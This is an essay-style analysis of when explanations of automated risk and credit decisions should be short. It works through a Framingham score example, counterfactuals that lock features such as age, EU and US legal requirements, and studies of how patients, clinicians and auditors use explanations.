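The program would need a rule for writing the second line. It could name every omitted feature that accounts for at least a quarter of the total attribution, whether it raised or lowered the risk. The line could then name asthma for the woman with pneumonia, even if her counterfactual mentioned only her breathing rate.

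The rule also needs to specify whom the man is compared with, since a clinic could remove the line about age by comparing him with others of his own age. For complex models, it needs to specify the attribution method too, because LIME and SHAP can rank the same features very differently.

The program could also check locked features without using attribution scores. It would unlock each one in turn and test whether changing it alone could reverse the decision. The man of 70 would then learn that he would have been at moderate risk at 39. If no permitted change could reverse a decision, the program could report that instead of returning nothing.

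The evidence for a layered display is indirect. In Bove's loan experiment, 36 of the 109 participants asked for more information or detail, and one wanted to see the weights of the features. In a separate experiment on car insurance prices, Bove let some participants explore the importance scores interactively. These participants were more satisfied, but their understanding did not improve significantly. Bove notes that Cheng and others had found the opposite, with better understanding and no gain in satisfaction.

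These results don't show how many readers would open the full list. People who ask for more detail in a questionnaire may not look for it during a ten-minute appointment, so the line about age should be visible from the start. That line could still mislead readers who assume that any feature it doesn't name is unimportant.

Researchers could settle much of this by testing three groups of clinicians on a model with a known fault. One group would see short lists, another long lists, and the third the counterfactual with the extra line. The researchers would also need to record how many clinicians in the third group opened the full list, and how often each group rejected correct predictions.

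## When sparsity should be required

A rule that explanations must be sparse could require providers to give a short explanation but let them give a longer one too, or it could bar them from showing anyone more than one or two features. The man of 64 with 15 Framingham points would get the sentence about his blood pressure under either rule, but with the limit he could never find out that age supplies 11 of his points.

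Most arguments for sparsity support requiring a short explanation, but not forbidding a longer one. People who get lost in long explanations need a short one, but a longer one that they can ignore does them little harm. Requiring a short explanation also stops a company from burying the reason for a decision on page 30 of a document. Forbidding longer explanations mostly serves other interests, such as protecting a trade secret or stopping people from gaming the model. In some of the experiments on New York flats, extra detail did make people worse at correcting an obvious error, but the model's weights were always on the screen rather than shown only on request.

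How much a reader needs depends on what he or she has to do. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies and start from the view that an explanation's success depends on its user and context as well as on the model. Five people might read the 64-year-old's result:

| Reader | What the reader must be able to do | Sensible rule |
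|---|---|---|
| Patient seeking advice | Choose a change that lowers his actual risk | Require a short explanation |
| Patient contesting a decision | Find a wrong record or an improper feature | Require a short explanation that also names heavily used locked features |
| Clinician at the bedside | Decide whether to believe the result, then act | Require a short explanation with the details within easy reach |
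| Developer | Find faults that affect many patients | No sparsity requirement |
| Outside auditor | Check the model and what patients were told | No sparsity requirement, and access to the model |

### A patient who wants advice

The case for sparsity is strongest here because the man can't change his age, can probably change only one or two habits at a time, and has a short appointment. A designer who locks age for this purpose helps him.

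But sparsity doesn't make the advice good, as the equally short explanation about HDL showed. He needs a change that lowers his actual risk, and to know that turning 65 could cancel the effect of that change on his score. A short explanation can include both, but a rule that only counts features won't ensure this.

The nearest counterfactual also shows him only the smallest change he could make, without showing how far he could lower his risk. Losing one point would lower his estimated risk from 21.6% to 18.4%, while the best possible cholesterol, HDL and blood pressure would lower it to 5.6%. Someone deciding whether to change how he lives would probably find the last figure more useful, but a search for the sparsest explanation would never produce it, because it involves three features. This is a reason to let his doctor show him more, even if the short explanation comes first.

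### A patient who contests the decision

Suppose a health insurer uses a similar model and charges the man more because he is at high risk. He might object that the insurer has the wrong data, that it shouldn't use a certain feature, or that the model relies on that feature too much.

A short counterfactual can help with the first objection. If the man reads that a blood pressure of 139 would have made the difference, and his own doctor has repeatedly measured 135, he knows he has a case. But this works only for the features the explanation includes. If the insurer has recorded the wrong year of birth and he is really 59, his correct age would bring him down to 14 points and moderate risk, but an explanation with age locked would not show this. Locking age makes sense when the explanation is meant as advice, since he can't change his age, but it isn't justified when he is looking for errors,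 since a clerk may have entered his age wrongly.

It also hides the grounds for his other two objections. He can't argue that the insurer relies too much on age if he doesn't know that it uses age. The best argument for brevity is that forty pages of weights might discourage a layperson like him from complaining at all. That supports giving him a short explanation first, with the heavily used locked features named in it, as in the layered display proposed earlier, but not withholding the rest from him or his lawyer.

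### What European law gives him

European law already requires brevity, largely to help people who want to contest a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her uncreditworthy. The explanation she received was short and, as far as the Austrian court could tell, contrary to the facts.

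The Austrian court's expert thought she should get much more, including her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For the Framingham score, that would be the points table with the man's points marked. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

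The Court of Justice held that an explanation must be concise and intelligible, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. But the company must enable the customer to understand which of her personal data it used, however complex its model is. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

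One sparse counterfactual would probably not be enough. The man can learn from the sentence about blood pressure that the insurer used his blood pressure, but not whether it used his age. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, goes slightly further than the judgment and says that people must be able to understand how a company used their data as well as which data it used. The Court also based the right to an explanation on the right to contest the decision. An explanation that hides the feature a person would most want to contest seems to defeat that purpose, however clear it is. But the Court left national courts to decide what is sufficient in each case.

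People have a separate right to see their own data and check that it is correct. The man could use it to find the wrong year of birth, but he wouldn't learn from a locked explanation that the error had changed his premium.

The ruling covers only decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such decisions rely on health data, the GDPR also restricts them, mainly to cases of explicit consent or substantial public interest. A doctor who weighs the Framingham score against her own judgement is probably outside the ruling, because her decision is not based solely on automated processing.

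The EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human takes part. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which reproduces the law, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not specify how many elements an explanation must include. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Leaving out a locked feature that decided the outcome would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

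Whether the man has this right depends on what the model is used for. Article 86 applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples, including setting the price of health insurance and assessing who is eligible for preventive screening. Identifying people who may need preventive care falls outside the annex's entry on public services, provided that nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude people. So the man may have a right to an explanation from his insurer but not from a clinic that uses a similar model to suggest a statin. Article 86 doesn't cover high-risk AI in medical devices, which belongs to a separate category.

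It is also unclear whether he could use the right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying the listed systems as high-risk, and most of the duties that follow, apply only from 2 December 2027. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin calls the postponement the most consequential change. Article 86 appears to apply already because it is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet.

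### Four reasons for refusing credit

American credit law contains the clearest official preference for short explanations. A lender that refuses an application must give its principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advises in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on Regulation B, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This is only advice, since the regulation itself sets no limit. The commentary gives no evidence for choosing four, and the experiment described earlier that varied the length of credit explanations tested no more than three features.

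Despite this preference for brevity, the commentary requires a lender to disclose every factor that was a principal reason for its decision, even if the applicant may not see how the factor relates to creditworthiness. This includes features that people can't change. If a lender automatically refuses minors, for example, it has to give that as the reason, which a counterfactual method that holds age fixed could not do.

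In another respect, the commentary requires less than a counterfactual would provide. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how long would have been enough.

The commentary also has to allow different ways of deciding which reasons are principal, and it describes two. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that group's average. The next table applies both methods to the man of 64, treating moderate risk as a pass and using invented averages.

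| Feature | His points | Average just below the threshold | His excess | Average of all patients | His excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 | 11.0 | 0 | 7.0 | +4.0 |
| Systolic pressure | 2 | 0.7 | +1.3 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Total cholesterol | 2 | 1.3 | +0.7 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Smoking | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
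| Total | 15 | 14.0 | +1.0 | 10.3 | +4.7 |

His main reason is age, by a wide margin, when he is compared with all patients. When he is compared with people just below the threshold, it is blood pressure, and age isn't a reason at all, because most people in that group are about as old as he is. A company could therefore follow the rule and still keep age off the notice by choosing its comparison. Such a minimum is worth having, but it protects people only if someone also sets the rule for choosing the comparison.

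### A clinician at the bedside

The man's doctor has to decide whether to believe the 21.6% figure and then what to prescribe. She has little time, and clinicians surveyed by Brown and colleagues preferred short lists. She may also be the last person who can catch a mistake before it affects him.

Developers can badly misjudge what clinicians in this position want. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following a Norwegian project team that had built a model to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The developers assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of how the model worked. The clinicians couldn't say what they wanted when asked directly, so the team showed them predictions for real infants without explanations and waited for questions.

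There was none for the first infant, because the model and the clinicians agreed. For the second, the model gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The team then watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same signs. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could go straight to the suspicious parts and judge for themselves.

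For the third infant, the graph drew the clinicians' attention to a clenched fist near the end of the video, which they thought was probably a coincidence. For the eighth, the model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. One said she first wondered what she had missed. She rewatched the video and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

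The clinicians wanted less explanation of the model than the developers had expected, but not less information. The graph was hardly sparse, since a three-minute video contains 36 five-second windows if they don't overlap. It suited the clinicians because they could compare it with evidence they already knew how to read. A doctor can use the points table for a Framingham score in much the same way. She can see that the man has two points for blood pressure and check whether 145 was a typical reading, whereas a single counterfactual gives her only one thing to check.

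The project provides little evidence about whether the clinicians' trust was warranted. It covered nine infants and three clinicians, and the paper doesn't report which infants turned out to have cerebral palsy. The team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment. Two of the paper's authors were also informants, and one of them could benefit financially if the system reaches the market. Sporsem and colleagues also warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto a model. If a clinician notices a clenched fist in a window that the model marked as risky, she may assume that the model noticed it too, although nothing in the graph shows that. And when the model's prediction differs from her own assessment, she may doubt herself instead of the model.

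People can check a prediction without reading more features, by asking for information that wouldn't appear in even a long list of them. In Röber and colleagues' interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians, about half asked, unprompted, about things like the training data, the sample size and how the developers had validated the model. Clinicians also wanted to know how certain a prediction was. One asked how she could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision that wasn't her own thought.

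American medical law puts more weight on checking than on brevity. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, recommends describing in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and how its makers validated it. It also recommends telling users about, for example, data missing for the particular patient. The man's doctor could review the basis for his result from the points table but not from the sentence about blood pressure. However, this is a condition for an exemption rather than a general duty to explain, since a manufacturer can submit to device regulation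 instead.

### Developers and auditors

A sparsity requirement doesn't help a developer who is looking for faults. Some faults, like the eye-injury code in the hospital mortality model, rank too low to appear in a short list. Developers also have time, tools and access to the whole model, so the usual reasons for brevity hardly apply.

Sparse counterfactuals can still help developers test a model. A developer could allow every feature to vary, change one at a time for thousands of patients, and count how often each change reverses the decision. In the pneumonia example, this would have revealed patients whom the program would have admitted if they had not had asthma. Together, these one-line results show far more of the model's behavior than a detailed explanation for one patient. For these tests, the developer should remove the restrictions that make counterfactuals sensible as advice, because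 absurd advice, such as to commit more juvenile crimes, can reveal a bug.

An outside auditor also has to consider that the company may choose what to show her. The simulation by Hinns and colleagues showed that a provider that avoids naming sensitive features can look honest in the first ten cases. She therefore needs to pick the cases herself and to know the distance measure, the locked features and the rule for breaking ties. She also needs the short explanations that patients received, because part of her job is to check whether those explanations were misleading.

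A company might object that this would expose its trade secrets or other people's data. In the cases its ruling covers, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the company to give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person concerned may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Secrecy can therefore justify sending some details to a regulator instead of the patient, but not withholding them from everyone.

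### Acting and checking

A rule that gives sparse explanations to people who act on a prediction and dense ones to people who check it would work for only some of these users. It works for the patient seeking advice and reasonably well for the auditor. It fails for the bedside clinician, who has to do both in the same few minutes, and for the patient contesting a decision, who can read only so much but needs to know about locked features.

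Röber and colleagues nearly reverse the rule. They conclude from their interviews with clinicians that importance scores may suit quick decisions, while counterfactuals or decision rules suit detailed analysis or audits better. The clinicians could read a chart of scores at a glance, even though it covered every feature, but needed more time to think through a counterfactual. One wondered why she should look at this alternative patient when there were endless others. The number of features is therefore a poor measure of how much effort an explanation takes.

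A better test is whether the omitted information could change what the reader does. Knowing that age supplies 11 of his points probably wouldn't change the man's decision to lower his blood pressure, but it might change when he has his risk checked again or whether he complains to the insurer. His doctor might do nothing differently if she already knows that the Framingham score relies on age, but she might do a great deal differently if an unfamiliar model relied on age in the same way. The same omission can therefore be harmless for one reader and serious for another with the same expertise.

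A drawback of the test is that someone, usually the company that made the decision, has to predict what each reader will want to do.

### Who chooses what to leave out

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan's central political objection is that whoever chooses which features an explanation discloses and which it withholds gains power over the recipient. For example, an insurer that sells a fitness programme could tell the man about his blood pressure but not his age. The explanation would be true, but he might buy the programme and stop asking questions.

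They also argue that good intentions don't solve the problem, because the insurer would have to know what the man is able and willing to change to choose the most useful features for him. It could guess, which would mean making choices on his behalf, or it could collect more information about his life. An explanation meant to respect his autonomy would then depend on paternalism or intrusion.

All explanations leave something out, but some allow more discretion than others. A doctor who explains a diagnosis omits most of medicine, and even a complete attribution chart depends on a choice of method and comparison group. A company that must list every feature can still put age near the bottom, but if it may name only one, it can leave age out entirely. This discretion is therefore a stronger objection to a limit on the number of features than to a requirement to put a short explanation first.

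Another reply is to fix the selection rule in advance instead of leaving the choice to the company. Regulation B is an attempt at this, but its two methods can produce different reasons for the same person. A regulator could require one method and one comparison group, and have auditors check that companies apply them. Companies would lose most of their discretion, though a fixed rule would still suit some people better than others.

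An insurer could also let the man choose which features to lock, or let him enter different values and see the result. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that a company reveals more of its model as it makes its explanations more useful. Someone who tried enough values could reconstruct much of the insurer's points table. That matters less for a published score such as Framingham than for a commercial model, and limiting the number of queries would reduce the risk. Even a few queries would be enough for the man with the wrong year of birth, who could enter his real age and see his risk category change.
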